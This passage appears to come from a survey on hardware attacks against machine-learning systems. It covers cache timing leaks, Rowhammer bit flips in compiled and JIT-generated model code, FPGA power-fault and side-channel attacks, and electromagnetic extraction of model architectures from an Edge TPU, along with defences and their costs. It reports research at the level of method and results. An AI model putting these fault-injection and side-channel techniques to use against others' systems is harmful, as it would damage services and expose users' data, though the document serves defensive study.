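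Giving each user a separate cache closes the leak but removes most of the benefit of sharing. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that this isolation made the median wait for the first token about 45% longer on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and several times longer on smaller models under heavy load. Their alternative keeps the shared cache but delays replies when many different continuations follow a sensitive opening text, as happens when someone is guessing. The delays reduced three published attacks to nearly random guessing. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes a similar compromise, in which the server isolates only shared openings whose reuse looks suspicious.

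### Why compiled code has its own weak bits

A compiled model has machine code specific to its layers and sizes, whereas an uncompiled one calls general-purpose routines. The compiled code contains loops, memory addresses and conditional branches, and an error in any of these can ruin the output regardless of the weights.

Suppose a loop adds up 256 products to compute one output. After each product, the processor adds one to a counter and jumps back to the start if the counter is less than or equal to 255. On Intel and AMD processors, the short instruction for "jump if less than or equal" is 01111110, and the one for "jump if greater" is 01111111. If the last bit flips, the processor leaves the loop after the first product and drops the other 255. Every output of that layer is then wrong, even though the weights are intact.

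*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues; preprint 2023, security conference 2025) was the first systematic study of bit flips in compiled model code. The researchers used two compilers, TVM and Glow, to build 16 programs from image models, and tested which single-bit flips in the code ruined each one. An image classifier counted as ruined if its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. About 2% of the code bits had this effect when flipped, an average of 16,599 per program.

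Quantisation gave little protection, because it does not protect the code and adds steps to convert between number formats. The quantised ResNet-50's code was more than twice as long as the full-precision version's and had nearly twice as many vulnerable bits. The quantised versions of two other networks had at most half as many vulnerable bits as their full-precision versions, but still more than 10,000 each.

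The attacker didn't need the victim's weights. Programs compiled from the same architecture share much of their code, so Chen and colleagues built ten substitute models with different weights and looked for bits that were vulnerable in all of them. About 70% of these bits were also vulnerable in the victim, compared with 2% of randomly chosen code bits.

Rowhammer attacks on a computer with DDR4 memory confirmed this. Across nine programs, with five attacks on each, an average of 1.4 bit flips reduced accuracy to random guessing, and none of the programs crashed. The three quantised models needed between 1.4 and 1.6 flips on average. These were small image classifiers running on a CPU, so the study left open whether faults in CPU memory could harm a language model running on a GPU.

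### JITterFlip: one flip on the CPU, a hundredfold delay

Many language-model servers now use a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which produces GPU code when the server first needs it and stores it for later requests. At each step, the CPU checks whether the stored code suits the current request, for example its batch size, and sends the work to the GPU, which does the arithmetic.

*JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks the CPU code that makes these decisions. If a bit flip reverses the check on stored code, the server rejects code it could have used and produces the same answer much more slowly. If a flip affects the step that sends work to the GPU, the GPU may skip part of the calculation, and the model produces gibberish.

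Few of the compiler's bits have either effect. The researchers found 36,861 conditional jumps in the relevant parts of PyTorch 2.9.1 and wrote a program that ranked them by how closely they seemed tied to one of the two decisions. For each effect, they simulated a flip in each of the 20 highest-ranked jumps. Five flips produced gibberish on at least one of four models, and ten at least doubled the response time. Twenty randomly chosen jumps produced neither effect. Five of the ten slowdowns worked on all four models, so the attacker needs to know the compiler version but nothing about the model.

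They then used Rowhammer on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA RTX 3090 and DDR4 main memory without ECC. One bit flip caused the gibberish and another caused the slowdown. The table measures gibberish by perplexity, which is 1 if a model assigns the correct text a probability of 100% and rises as that probability falls.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Response time before | Response time after |
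|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.78 | 2,524 | 0.85 s | 105.9 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.1 | 120 million | 0.79 s | 76.5 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.9 | 411 million | 0.73 s | 77.9 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.04 | 14,600 | 1.05 s | 107.3 s |

The slow replies contained the same 32 tokens as the normal ones. A server in this state could handle only about 1% of its usual traffic. Tests of output quality would not detect the problem, but any operator who tracks response times would notice a wait of over a minute. The cause would be harder to find, because the weights, the GPU and the answers would all appear normal.

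Defences for weights don't help against these faults. Wang and colleagues tested two of them on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. FaR rewires parts of the model in advance so that no single weight matters too much, and LM-Fix detects and repairs altered weights while the model runs. Both worked against flips in the weights, with LM-Fix repairing four out of four. But with either defence in place, one flip in the compiler's code still raised perplexity more than 35,000-fold, and another made replies at least 184 times slower.

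### Protecting the code

Code is easier to check than a cache because it should not change after loading. An operator can hash the compiled code in memory at intervals and compare the hash with a trusted value. This takes little processor time, but a fault can do damage before the next check. If the server generates code, it has to hash that code as soon as it is ready to obtain the trusted value.

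Wang and colleagues also suggest performing critical tests twice. This would catch a single flip immediately but add instructions to code that runs at every step, and they did not measure the overhead. A common defence that blocks illegal jumps would not help, because the flipped instruction sends the processor down a valid path in the program. The code that performs the checks is also in memory, so an attacker with a second usable flip could disable it.

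Server memory usually has ECC, which would correct the single bit flip that JITterFlip needs. Wang and colleagues point to published attacks that get past ECC on DDR4 servers, but they didn't test their own attack on such a machine.

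## Faults and power leaks between users of a shared FPGA

Error correction protects weights while they are in memory, but not while they are being transferred to the accelerator. On an FPGA, another user's circuit can corrupt them during that transfer by disturbing the power supply. A circuit that senses small voltage changes in the same supply can also reveal what a neighbouring circuit is processing. Both attacks require two users to have circuits on one chip at the same time. Amazon, the cloud provider most of these researchers have in mind, does not allow this.

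### One power supply for every user

An operator who shares an FPGA gives each user a separate region of the chip. The regions share no logic, so one user's circuit can't read or change another's signals. But all the regions draw current from the same regulators, capacitors and metal lines. When many transistors switch at once, the extra current they draw lowers the voltage around them until the supply catches up, and logic runs more slowly at the lower voltage.

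A malicious user can exploit the shared power supply in two ways, without physical access to the FPGA. They can run a circuit that wastes a lot of power in short bursts, which slows a neighbour's logic until it misses its clock deadlines and produces errors. They can also detect when the neighbour is drawing more power by running a circuit that measures its own delay.

### Deep-Dup: one weight overwrites the next

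*Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) describes an early fault attack on an accelerator that copies its weights from external memory into an on-chip buffer, one package per clock cycle. A package holds as many bits as the channel can carry at once. At each clock tick, the buffer stores whatever value is on its input lines.

The circuits that generate the clock have their own power supply, so when the voltage of the main logic drops, the data arrives late but the clock keeps its normal rate. Suppose the packages carry the values 12, −7, 30 and 4, and the voltage drops while −7 is on its way. At the next tick, −7 is still on the buffer's input lines, so the buffer stores it again. The buffer ends up with 12, −7, −7 and 4, and the value 30 is lost.

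The copy of the weights in external memory is still correct, so a checksum of it would not detect the fault. Limiting the size of weights wouldn't help much either, since the wrong value is a real weight from the same model. However, the attacker has to repeat the fault whenever the accelerator reloads its weights, which in these designs happens for every image.

Most duplications do little harm. A hundred random ones lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit VGG-11 from 90.23% to 90.04%. The attacker therefore has to find the packages whose duplication does the most damage, and Deep-Dup uses an evolutionary search to find them. It starts from a random set of packages, combines their positions to propose new candidates, and keeps those that raise the model's loss the most. It then adds the best one to the attack and starts the next round.

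Unlike progressive bit search, this method needs no gradients, so a black-box attacker, who has no copy of the model, can test each fault on the running victim model. The attacker still needs some test images, access to the model's output scores, and a way to tell when weights are being transferred. An on-chip voltage sensor can detect these transfers because they use much less power than computation.

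Rakin and colleagues divided a development board between a victim and an attacker, and gave 13.38% of the chip to the attacker's power-wasting circuits. These were ring oscillators, loops of logic that switch continuously at the highest speed they can. In a separate test, 84.84% of the attempted faults succeeded. A modified oscillator that passes the design tools' check for such loops succeeded 58.91% of the time.

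The table shows how many duplications an attacker with a full copy of the model needed to ruin it. Each count is the best of three runs.

| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Duplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Small images | 90.8% | 10.9% | 28 |
| VGG-11 | Small images | 90.4% | 10.9% | 77 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 70.8% | 0.2% | 1 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.4% | 0.2% | 106 |
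| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 73.0% | 0.2% | 175 |

Progressive bit search needed far fewer changes than duplication to ruin ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Duplication does less damage than flipping a top bit because it only replaces a weight with another ordinary weight.

The black-box results are measurements from the board. After 26 duplications, ResNet-50 misclassified every ostrich, the class the researchers had picked at random. Its overall accuracy also fell from 73% to 47%, which an owner would probably notice. After 20 duplications, YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in photographs, almost stopped detecting people, and its average precision for them fell from 0.60 to 0.05. Each duplication took 100 steps of trial and error, and the board needed 0.59 seconds per image for ResNet-50, so finding 26 duplications would take at least 25 minutes of queries.

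*Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (Moini, Tian and colleagues, 2020) describes another group's unsuccessful attack on an Intel FPGA, in which heavy power use caused no classification errors. The circuit had wide timing margins, and the network tolerated the faults that did occur. Random faults also had almost no effect in Deep-Dup. The danger depends on how much timing margin the designer left and on whether the attacker can choose which transfers to disturb.

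Rakin and colleagues also tested several defences:

- **Larger models** need more faults. Quadrupling the size of ResNet-20 raised the number needed to misclassify one class from 14 to 21.
- **Keeping sensitive layers on the chip**, which has no room for a whole large model, means that their weights never cross the vulnerable channel. With the first two layers and the last one protected, the same attack on ResNet-20 needed 29 faults instead of 14.
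- **Sending the weights in a new random order each time** worked best. After 180 faults, a black-box attacker had reduced ResNet-20 only to 53.3%. But the paper cites earlier work in which such shuffling used up to nine times as much energy and cut throughput by a factor of 3.7. A fixed shuffled order had no effect.

### FLARE: a circuit loaded into the wrong region

A shared FPGA is also vulnerable when the operator loads a new user's circuit while the others keep running. The circuit arrives as a configuration file called a bitstream, which includes the address of the chip region where the circuit should go. In *FLARE*, Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues (2025) disturbed the power supply while the chip was loading that address. The new circuit then went to the wrong region and overwrote part of another user's circuit.

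An earlier attack by some of the same researchers corrupted the contents of the bitstream instead. It took 40 milliseconds, and the bitstream's checksum detected it every time. FLARE takes only 200 microseconds because the address is a tiny part of the file. FLARE also passes the checksum, which covers the circuit's data but not where the circuit is placed. The damage lasts until someone reconfigures the whole chip, whereas a Deep-Dup fault disappears the next time the weights load correctly.

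The researchers tested the attack on a Pynq-Z1, a small development board, with 10,000 attempts on each type of victim. The victims were a large set of adders and two encryption circuits. The attack disrupted the adders or the circuits that monitored them. One encryption circuit began producing wrong results after five attempts, but the other's position on the chip protected it from every attempt.

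The FLARE experiments did not involve a neural network, but an accelerator's multiply-add units are configured in the same way and should be just as easy to overwrite. The attacker can't choose what replaces them, so FLARE is better suited to making a model fail than to controlling its output. The attack also depended on a loading program developed for research that lets any user see when it is busy. Hiding that status and checking the address before writing to the chip would make the attack harder.

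### Reading digits from voltage changes

An attacker needs a sensor fast enough to follow individual clock cycles to spy on another user. Attackers usually use a time-to-digital converter, which sends a signal down a long chain of identical logic elements and records how far it gets before the next clock tick. Each element delays the signal by 5 to 25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If a drop in voltage slows the signal by 1% over a 10-nanosecond cycle, it falls 100 picoseconds behind, which is four elements at 25 picoseconds each.

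Moini and colleagues used such a sensor to recover 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits from a binarised network, which takes quantisation to the extreme of making every weight either −1 or +1. The first layer took in one pixel per clock cycle. Black background pixels have the value 0 and cause little switching when the circuit adds them up, while bright pixels have values close to 255 and cause much more. The voltage readings therefore follow the image pixel by pixel, and an attacker can separate the digit from its background with a simple threshold, without knowing the weights.

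A single reading is too noisy to use, so the researchers had the victim process the same image thousands of times and averaged the readings. After about 200 repeats, the digit was recognisable. With 3,000 repeats on a development board, the correlation between the recovered image and the original was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. With 6,000 repeats on one of Amazon's F1 cloud servers, it was 0.72, or 0.55 when the sensor and the victim were on different parts of the chip. For pictures of clothes, the method recovered the outline but not the texture.

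Handwritten digits are an easy target because they are nearly black and white. Later work added machine learning to the reconstruction, but attacks with on-chip sensors still worked only on small greyscale images.

### What Hamming weight reveals about a photograph

Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, applied the method to colour photographs from ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for image classifiers. Photographs are harder because power use doesn't simply rise with brightness. It depends mainly on how many bits switch, which in turn depends on how many bits of the pixel's value are 1. Engineers call that count the Hamming weight. Two neighbouring shades of grey show the difference:

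| Brightness | Stored byte | Hamming weight |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 01111111 | 7 |
| 128 | 10000000 | 1 |

The eye can't distinguish brightness levels 127 and 128, but multiplying by 127 should cause far more switching because its Hamming weight, the number of 1s in its binary form, is 7 rather than 1. A nearly black pixel with a brightness of 1 has the same Hamming weight as the mid-grey 128. A byte has only nine possible Hamming weights, and 70 of the 256 brightness levels share a weight of 4, so even a perfect measurement of Hamming weight would leave most pixels ambiguous.

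A map of a photograph's Hamming weights often retains enough information to classify the photograph. Etim and colleagues converted ImageNet's training photographs into such maps, trained five classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on 50,000 other photographs converted in the same way. The classifiers chose the correct class out of 1,000 for 58.6% to 74.2% of the photographs, while the best ordinary classifier in the study scored 84.1% on the original photographs. The test used only software and assumed that the attacker had measured every Hamming weight correctly.

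The hardware results were much weaker. The attack recovered Hamming-weight maps of nine photographs from voltage readings on a PYNQ-Z2, another small development board. Three had low contrast, and no classifier identified any of them. Each of the other six was identified by at least one classifier, but an attacker wouldn't know which classifier to believe. The best classifier identified four of the nine, and the one that had scored 74.2% in software identified two. Nine images are too few for a reliable success rate, but the gap suggests that measurement noise destroys much of the information available in the software test.

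### What the sensor measured and what a model filled in

The paper also includes full-size colour reconstructions of five other photographs, which look better than the sensor data alone would allow. That data yields a grid of 222 × 222 values. If the accelerator processes red, green and blue together, as faster designs do, the attacker gets only one combined value per position and so can make only a greyscale picture. An off-the-shelf colouring program then guesses the colours, and ordinary image scaling enlarges the result.

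Etim and colleagues used structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images, to measure how much the colouring added. The recovered greyscale images scored 0.417 on average against the original colour photographs, and adding colour did not change the score. The colours were plausible guesses that nothing in the voltage readings supported. Shrinking the originals to 222 × 222 and enlarging them again gave 0.781, so most of the loss came from the attack rather than the low resolution.

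If the accelerator processes the three colours one after another, the attacker can measure each separately, so the colours in the picture are real. The average score was only slightly higher, at about 0.43. All these pictures rely on the assumption that power use follows brightness, which the researchers consider optimistic.

The experiment was easier than a real attack in several other ways:

- The victim was a single filter of a network's first layer, with no other layers running. Later layers would add noise, and their values are only indirectly related to the image.
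- The victim ran at 25 MHz, while accelerators on cloud FPGAs typically run at 100 to 300 MHz. The slower clock gave the sensor about two readings per victim cycle.
- The researchers amplified the victim's power signal, and no other users were on the chip.
- The attacker knew the network's architecture, how the circuit scheduled its work, and when each image started.
- The victim had to process the identical image more than once, because the sensor's buffer could hold only half an image. Collecting the data took about 33 minutes per image, mostly because of a slow connection to the host computer.

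An attacker could get some of these advantages. Many accelerators use public designs. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes attacks that used on-chip voltage readings to identify networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16, and how much work the circuit did in parallel. A faster connection would shorten data collection to seconds or less. The clock speed is a more serious obstacle, because at 200 MHz the same sensor would take one reading every four victim cycles. The researchers leave open whether faster sensors and more averaging could compensate.

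### Why changing the pixels does not protect them

Etim and colleagues also tried a defence that disguises the image before it reaches the accelerator. A fixed lookup table replaces each pixel value with another that has a different Hamming weight and differs in brightness by at most 30, 60 or 90 levels. The table below shows the effect of the 90-level limit on all 50,000 test photographs. The figures for the attacker again assume perfect measurements.

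| Model | Owner's accuracy, original images | Owner's accuracy, altered images | Attacker's accuracy, original images | Attacker's accuracy, altered images | Attacker's accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 2.4% | 63.6% | 52.9% | 54.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 5.8% | 68.2% | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| MobileNet V3 | 74.1% | 14.4% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 54.1% |
| Vision Transformer | 79.7% | 23.5% | 59.3% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
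| ConvNeXt | 84.1% | 49.8% | 74.2% | 66.6% | 71.5% |

With this defence, the attacker would recognise the images more often than the owner's model does. Even at the smallest limit, VGG-19's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 28.5% for the owner, but only from 63.6% to 60.6% for the attacker's version.

The failure comes from the rule for choosing replacements, which makes the largest possible change in brightness for each step of Hamming weight. It moves each pixel's brightness by nearly the full limit but its Hamming weight by only one. This mostly harms the owner's model, which relies on brightness, rather than the attacker's, which relies on Hamming weight. The reverse rule, which might replace 128 with 127, would be more sensible. At a limit of 30, it would change the Hamming weight by 3.5 on average and brightness by only 15.6 levels. The researchers calculated these figures but didn't test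 the rule's effect on accuracy.

A better rule would still have the other weakness, that the table never changes. An attacker who knows the table can apply it to the training photographs and retrain, as the last column shows. Etim and colleagues conclude that a robust defence needs changes that are random or depend on the image.

### FPGA sharing in practice

The main objection to all these attacks is that cloud customers don't share FPGAs. When Amazon introduced its F1 servers in 2016, its representative Jeff Barr wrote that the FPGAs were "dedicated to the instance", meaning one customer's virtual machine, according to AIwire's *AWS Embraces FPGAs, ‘Elastic’ GPUs* (2016). AWS, Amazon's cloud division, scheduled F1's retirement for December 20, 2025. AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances* describes its successor, which has one, two or eight whole FPGAs, and Etim and colleagues confirm that each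 still serves one customer at a time. According to AWS documentation, the FPGA is "cleared" when a new virtual machine starts, so customers don't inherit each other's circuits either.

Moini and colleagues rented an F1 server and put both the victim and the sensor on its FPGA themselves. They showed that the leak exists on a commercial cloud server, with its real power supply and Amazon's own circuitry running on the same chip. They did not show one customer spying on another, because F1 didn't make that possible.

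Etim and colleagues accept the objection and say their results apply to a future they expect. They argue that researchers have already built systems for sharing FPGAs, that providers are exploring the idea to use their hardware more fully, and that the risks should be understood before sharing becomes common. They also cite work on attacks across supposedly isolated partitions. The economic argument is reasonable because a small accelerator leaves most of a large FPGA idle. But Rakin and colleagues made the same prediction in 2020, and six years later Amazon still rents out only whole chips.

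A more immediate risk exists even when only one customer uses the FPGA. Companies often build FPGA designs partly from circuit blocks licensed from other firms. Moini and colleagues point out that such a block could put a hidden voltage sensor on the same chip as the accelerator. The block's supplier would still need a way to get the readings out.

### Defences for a shared chip

An operator can inspect circuits before loading them. Amazon's design check rejects simple ring oscillators because they contain a loop of logic with no storage element. But Deep-Dup and FLARE also worked with modified oscillators that pass such checks. Rakin and colleagues note that ordinary-looking circuits, such as parts of an encryption unit, can waste power just as well. Sensors may be even harder to ban, because they can use the same fast carry logic as an ordinary adder.

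Voltage monitors are meant to detect attacks in progress. One published design disconnects the suspicious user's circuit, and another stops the clock of the user affected by the faults. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, both rely on the power-wasting circuit staying active for a long time, so a 200-microsecond attack should escape them, but they didn't test this. Deep-Dup's bursts last about 50 nanoseconds, and most of the voltage drops they caused were smaller than those from the victim's own network, so it would be hard to set an alarm threshold that detects them without many false alarms.

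A monitor of this kind can't detect a passive sensor, which draws little power. To reduce leaks, Moini and colleagues suggest surrounding the accelerator with circuits that switch heavily to hide its power use, or processing the pixels in a different order for each image. They didn't test either idea. The extra switching would use power and chip area, and a changing pixel order would complicate a design that gets its speed from processing pixels in sequence.

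Giving each customer a whole chip prevents attacks between customers on the same FPGA without any need to detect them. However, it leaves hardware idle, because a customer whose accelerator fills a tenth of an F2 chip still has to rent all of it.

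## Reading a model's design from the Edge TPU's electromagnetic emissions

Giving each customer a whole chip doesn't protect the model from an attacker who has the device in hand. Attackers can often get physical access to Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for products such as cameras and phones. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) placed a probe over an Edge TPU and used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to recover the designs of 18 neural networks, but not their weights.

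### A chip with few published details

The Edge TPU performs up to four trillion operations per second on about two watts. To run a finished model on it, a developer converts the model to 8-bit integers and passes it through a public compiler. Google doesn't disclose how the compiler rearranges the work, or the chip's instruction set. Some of the internal layout is known from *An Evaluation of Edge TPU Accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Seshadri, 2021), which discusses the main features of three classes of the chip.

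Kurian and colleagues treated the chip as a black box and learned its clock speed from the emissions, which were strongest at 500 MHz. That fits the advertised performance. If the chip has a grid of 64 × 64 units, as earlier research assumed, and each does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, the total is

64 × 64 × 2 × 500 million ≈ 4.1 trillion operations per second

### Why layers look different in a recording

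The probe's recording, called a trace, shows how the signal's strength changes over time. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and repeats the same calculation at each position, so its part of the trace has a repeating pattern. For the nonlinear functions, Mohammadi and colleagues describe sharp spikes for ReLU and smooth curves for softmax, which turns a network's final scores into probabilities.

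A layer with more filters requires more multiplications, which changes the length and shape of its segment of the trace. However, an attacker can't simply convert running time into layer size. *Online Performance and Power Prediction for Edge TPU via Comprehensive Characterization* reports that the chip's performance changes in steps as models grow, and that a good estimate has to include how much on-chip and external memory the models use. An attacker can avoid needing a conversion formula by comparing the trace with traces of real layers.

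A layer's emissions also depend on the layers before it. Kurian and colleagues built two small networks with identical second layers. One network had 8 filters in its first layer and the other had 32, which gave the second layer four times as much data to process. The second layer's traces looked very different in the two networks.

### Earlier attacks on embedded networks

In 2019 Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek recovered the layers and weights of small networks from the emissions and timing of simple microcontrollers, which do one calculation at a time. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu then recovered one-bit weights from the power draw of an FPGA that added up to 1,024 numbers in parallel (*MaskedNet*, 2019). Treff, Tiemann and colleagues used an oscilloscope that cost less than $500 to recover the structure of models running on a commercial product, Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 (*Extracting Machine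 Learning Models from IoT ML Accelerators*).

In several later attacks, researchers trained a classifier on traces recorded from many known networks, then used it to identify the victim's network. Such a classifier can't recognise a layer configuration missing from its training data, and including every configuration is impractical because earlier layers influence later ones.

### One layer at a time

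TPUXtract has no training phase. The attacker records the victim model's emissions once and cuts off the start of the trace, where the device converts the input to 8-bit form. The attacker then runs every plausible first layer on the same device and records each one. A program slides each candidate trace along the victim's trace and measures how closely they match at each position. The best match identifies the layer and shows where its segment begins.

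For the second layer, the attacker builds two-layer networks that start with the identified first layer and differ only in the second. This gives each candidate second layer an input of the right size. The attacker again keeps the best match and continues until the victim's trace has no more layers.

The method works because a layer's emissions don't depend on layers that haven't run yet. Suppose a network has four layers, with three possibilities for each. An attacker who has to match the whole network at once faces

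3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations

but one who settles each layer before moving on needs only

3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 candidates

The real search covers the hyperparameters of each layer, which are the settings that a developer chooses before training:

| Layer type | Settings that vary | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Number and size of filters, step between positions, treatment of image edges, nonlinear function | 432 |
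| Depthwise convolution (a cheaper kind that filters each channel separately) | Filter size, step, edges, nonlinear function | 48 |
| Pooling (shrinks the image by merging neighbouring values) | Window size, step, edges, maximum or average | 48 |
| Fully connected | 1 to 1,000 outputs, five nonlinear functions | 5,000 |

That makes 5,528 candidates per layer. An attacker who works through the 28-layer MobileNet V1 one layer at a time has 154,784 candidates to test. Testing all 28 layers together would mean searching a number of combinations that is 105 digits long.

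### Results, equipment and access

Kurian and colleagues tested 18 public models from Google's Coral project for the Edge TPU. These classify images, find objects, outline them or detect human poses, and have between 28 and 242 layers. The attack identified every hyperparameter in 14 models and made one or two mistakes in each of the other four, for an average accuracy of 99.91%. In MobileNet V2, it got one of 308 hyperparameters wrong, identifying a layer with 965 outputs as having 963. Such mistakes didn't affect the identification of later layers.

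The accuracy figure doesn't cover all the connections between layers. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers by adding them or placing them side by side. The attack recognised these layers, but a trace doesn't show where the second input came from. For additions, the researchers could find out by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero and watching for a drop in activity. An attacker would need a way to zero those weights inside the victim's model, such as fault injection, and the test didn't work for outputs placed side by side. The experiments therefore assumed that the attacker guessed the connections correctly.

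The list of candidates also limits the result, because it includes only filter counts that are powers of two, from 8 to 2,048. An attacker can add others, but each one lengthens the search, which already takes about three hours per layer. At that rate, MobileNet V1 would take three and a half days and the 242-layer model about a month. The researchers suggest trying the most likely layers first.

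The researchers used a commercial probe station with a motorised table, a high-end oscilloscope and an instrument that starts each recording when it detects a chosen signal pattern. They removed the board's cooling fan to get the probe closer. They had to feed the target model inputs of the right size and load their own models onto the device, but they didn't need administrator rights, the target model's outputs or its training data.

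TPUXtract demonstrated its attack on a commercial chip in a laboratory, using a Coral development board on which it is easy to load models. Loading them could be much harder on a finished product that accepts only its maker's software. An attacker might instead record traces of the candidate models on a separate board with the same chip, but those traces might not match the target's as well. The researchers reported the vulnerability to Google.

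### What a thief can do with the architecture

A news release from NC State, the researchers' university, quotes Kurian as saying that the process has "effectively made a copy of the AI model". This is a stronger claim than the paper's. The attack recovers the architecture and hyperparameters but no weights, so the copy can't classify anything until someone trains it.

The architecture still has some value. A competitor who copies a custom design saves the work of developing it and can train it on other data. The benefit is smaller if the product uses a published design, as many do, but even then the attacker learns which one. This can help with later attacks, since CoarseHammer and attacks that recover weights from power or emissions depend on knowing the architecture. Memory traffic can also reveal the architecture.

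Weights are much harder to recover than a model's design. TPUXtract needed only one trace per candidate, while an attacker who wants weights has to compare many traces. Parallel hardware makes the attack harder still because it uses many weights at once. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an attack on a highly parallel accelerator, but the attack could recover only filters with a single input channel and a single output channel.

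Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, improved on the BarraCUDA attack by modelling the combined power use of the 32 threads that a GPU runs together. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small 8-bit network on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, the successor to the board used in BarraCUDA. This took an average of 100,000 to 300,000 traces, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. They isolated each weight by choosing inputs that cancelled out the others. In exploratory work, they also detected leakage from a desktop GPU running a language model, from a metre away through glass.

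Recovering a whole model is much harder than recovering one layer. According to Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, no attack had extracted every layer of a realistic trained network from an edge device. In their simulations, an attacker who knew the architecture and had noise-free measurements needed 5,000 traces to build a working copy of an eight-layer image classifier and 20,000 for the 11-layer VGG-11. For ResNet-18, 200,000 traces were not enough. When they added noise at the level they estimated for BarraCUDA's measurements, the attacker recovered only a third of the weights in the first layer of a trained network, and under 2% in the second, from 12 million traces.

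Qaiss and colleagues found two main reasons the weights are hard to recover. Networks discard information as they process an input, so values in deep layers vary less and the attacker has less to compare. Floating-point rounding also makes neighbouring weights produce identical sums. Integer sums don't have this rounding, so 8-bit models like those on the Edge TPU may be easier to steal, but they left that question to future work.

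### Masking

The best-known defence against power analysis is masking, which splits each sensitive value into random shares and processes them separately. Suppose part of a network subtracts one pixel from another, and the pixels are 100 and 40. The hardware picks a new random number for each pixel on every run and subtracts it to get the second share:

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Difference |
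|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| First run, random share | 37 | 25 | 12 |
| First run, remaining share | 63 | 15 | 48 |
| Second run, random share | 81 | 6 | 75 |
| Second run, remaining share | 19 | 34 | −15 |

The two results add up to 60 on both runs. An attacker who knows the pixels would predict the power draw from 100 and 40, but the chip works on different numbers each time, so the prediction no longer matches. In practice the numbers usually wrap around at a fixed limit, which makes each share completely random on its own. An attacker can still measure both shares and combine the readings, and a designer can respond by using more shares.

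Masking is easy to apply to sums but not to nonlinear functions such as ReLU. For example, ReLU should turn a sum of −20 into 0. If that sum is split into the shares 30 and −50, applying ReLU to each share gives 30 and 0, which add up to 30. A masked accelerator therefore needs special circuits for nonlinear functions. In MaskedNet, the first accelerator of this kind, Dubey and colleagues measured 2.8 times the delay and 2.3 times the chip area of the unprotected design.

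### Protecting a chip that cannot change

Nobody can add such circuits to an Edge TPU already in a product. The chip has a fixed set of operations and can't run an "if" statement. The same group at NC State therefore moved the defence into training. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) train several versions of each layer and pick one at random every time the model runs. A network with six protected layers and two versions of each has 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so the weights the attacker is trying to measure keep changing.

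To make every combination of layer versions work, the program picks one version of each layer at random for each small batch of training data and updates only those versions. A penalty for similarity keeps the versions different from one another.

On the chip, multiplication replaces the missing "if". To select the second of three versions, the chip calculates

(version 1 × 0) + (version 2 × 1) + (version 3 × 0)

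In convolutional layers the compiler doesn't allow the weights to change, so the chip runs all the versions in random order and multiplies their outputs by 0 or 1. Most of that work goes to waste, which helps explain the overhead:

| Model | Protected layers | Versions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Running time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser | Both | 2 | 96.6% | 97.2% | 3.4× | 2.3× |
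| Digit recogniser | Both | 8 | 96.6% | 96.1% | 5.1× | 4.3× |
| Small-image classifier | All six | 2 | 72.4% | 71.9% | 2.6× | 2.1× |
| EfficientNet | First two | 3 | 87.4% | 87.1% | 3.2× | 1.04× |

Training the digit recogniser also took about twice as long with two versions and 30 times as long with eight. EfficientNet became three times slower even though only two of its layers were protected.

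To measure the remaining leakage, the researchers used a standard statistical test. It compares traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs:

t = difference between the two averages / √(variance₁ / n₁ + variance₂ / n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces in the two groups. A score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. Switching between versions increases the variance, which lowers the score.

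With two versions, the peak score for the digit recogniser's second layer fell from 312 to 101. Because the score grows with the square root of the number of traces, an attacker would need roughly ten times as many traces to get back to 312. This makes the attack harder, but 101 is still far above the threshold of 4.5. The first layer's peak score barely fell, from 155 to 152.

Eight versions with a much stronger penalty for similarity brought most of the second layer's readings below 4.5, although its peak stayed slightly above. The first layer still peaked at 42. However, this test used 20,000 traces, compared with 100,000 in the earlier one. At 100,000 traces, the same leaks would give readings about 2.2 times as high, peaking at roughly 94 in the first layer and at least 10 in the second. The defence reduces leakage considerably, but an attacker who can keep measuring would still detect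 what remains.

The defence also doesn't stop TPUXtract, because the defence assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture. To hide the architecture, Kurian and colleagues suggest inserting dummy operations at random points or running other work on the chip at the same time. They tested neither method, and both would use processing time.

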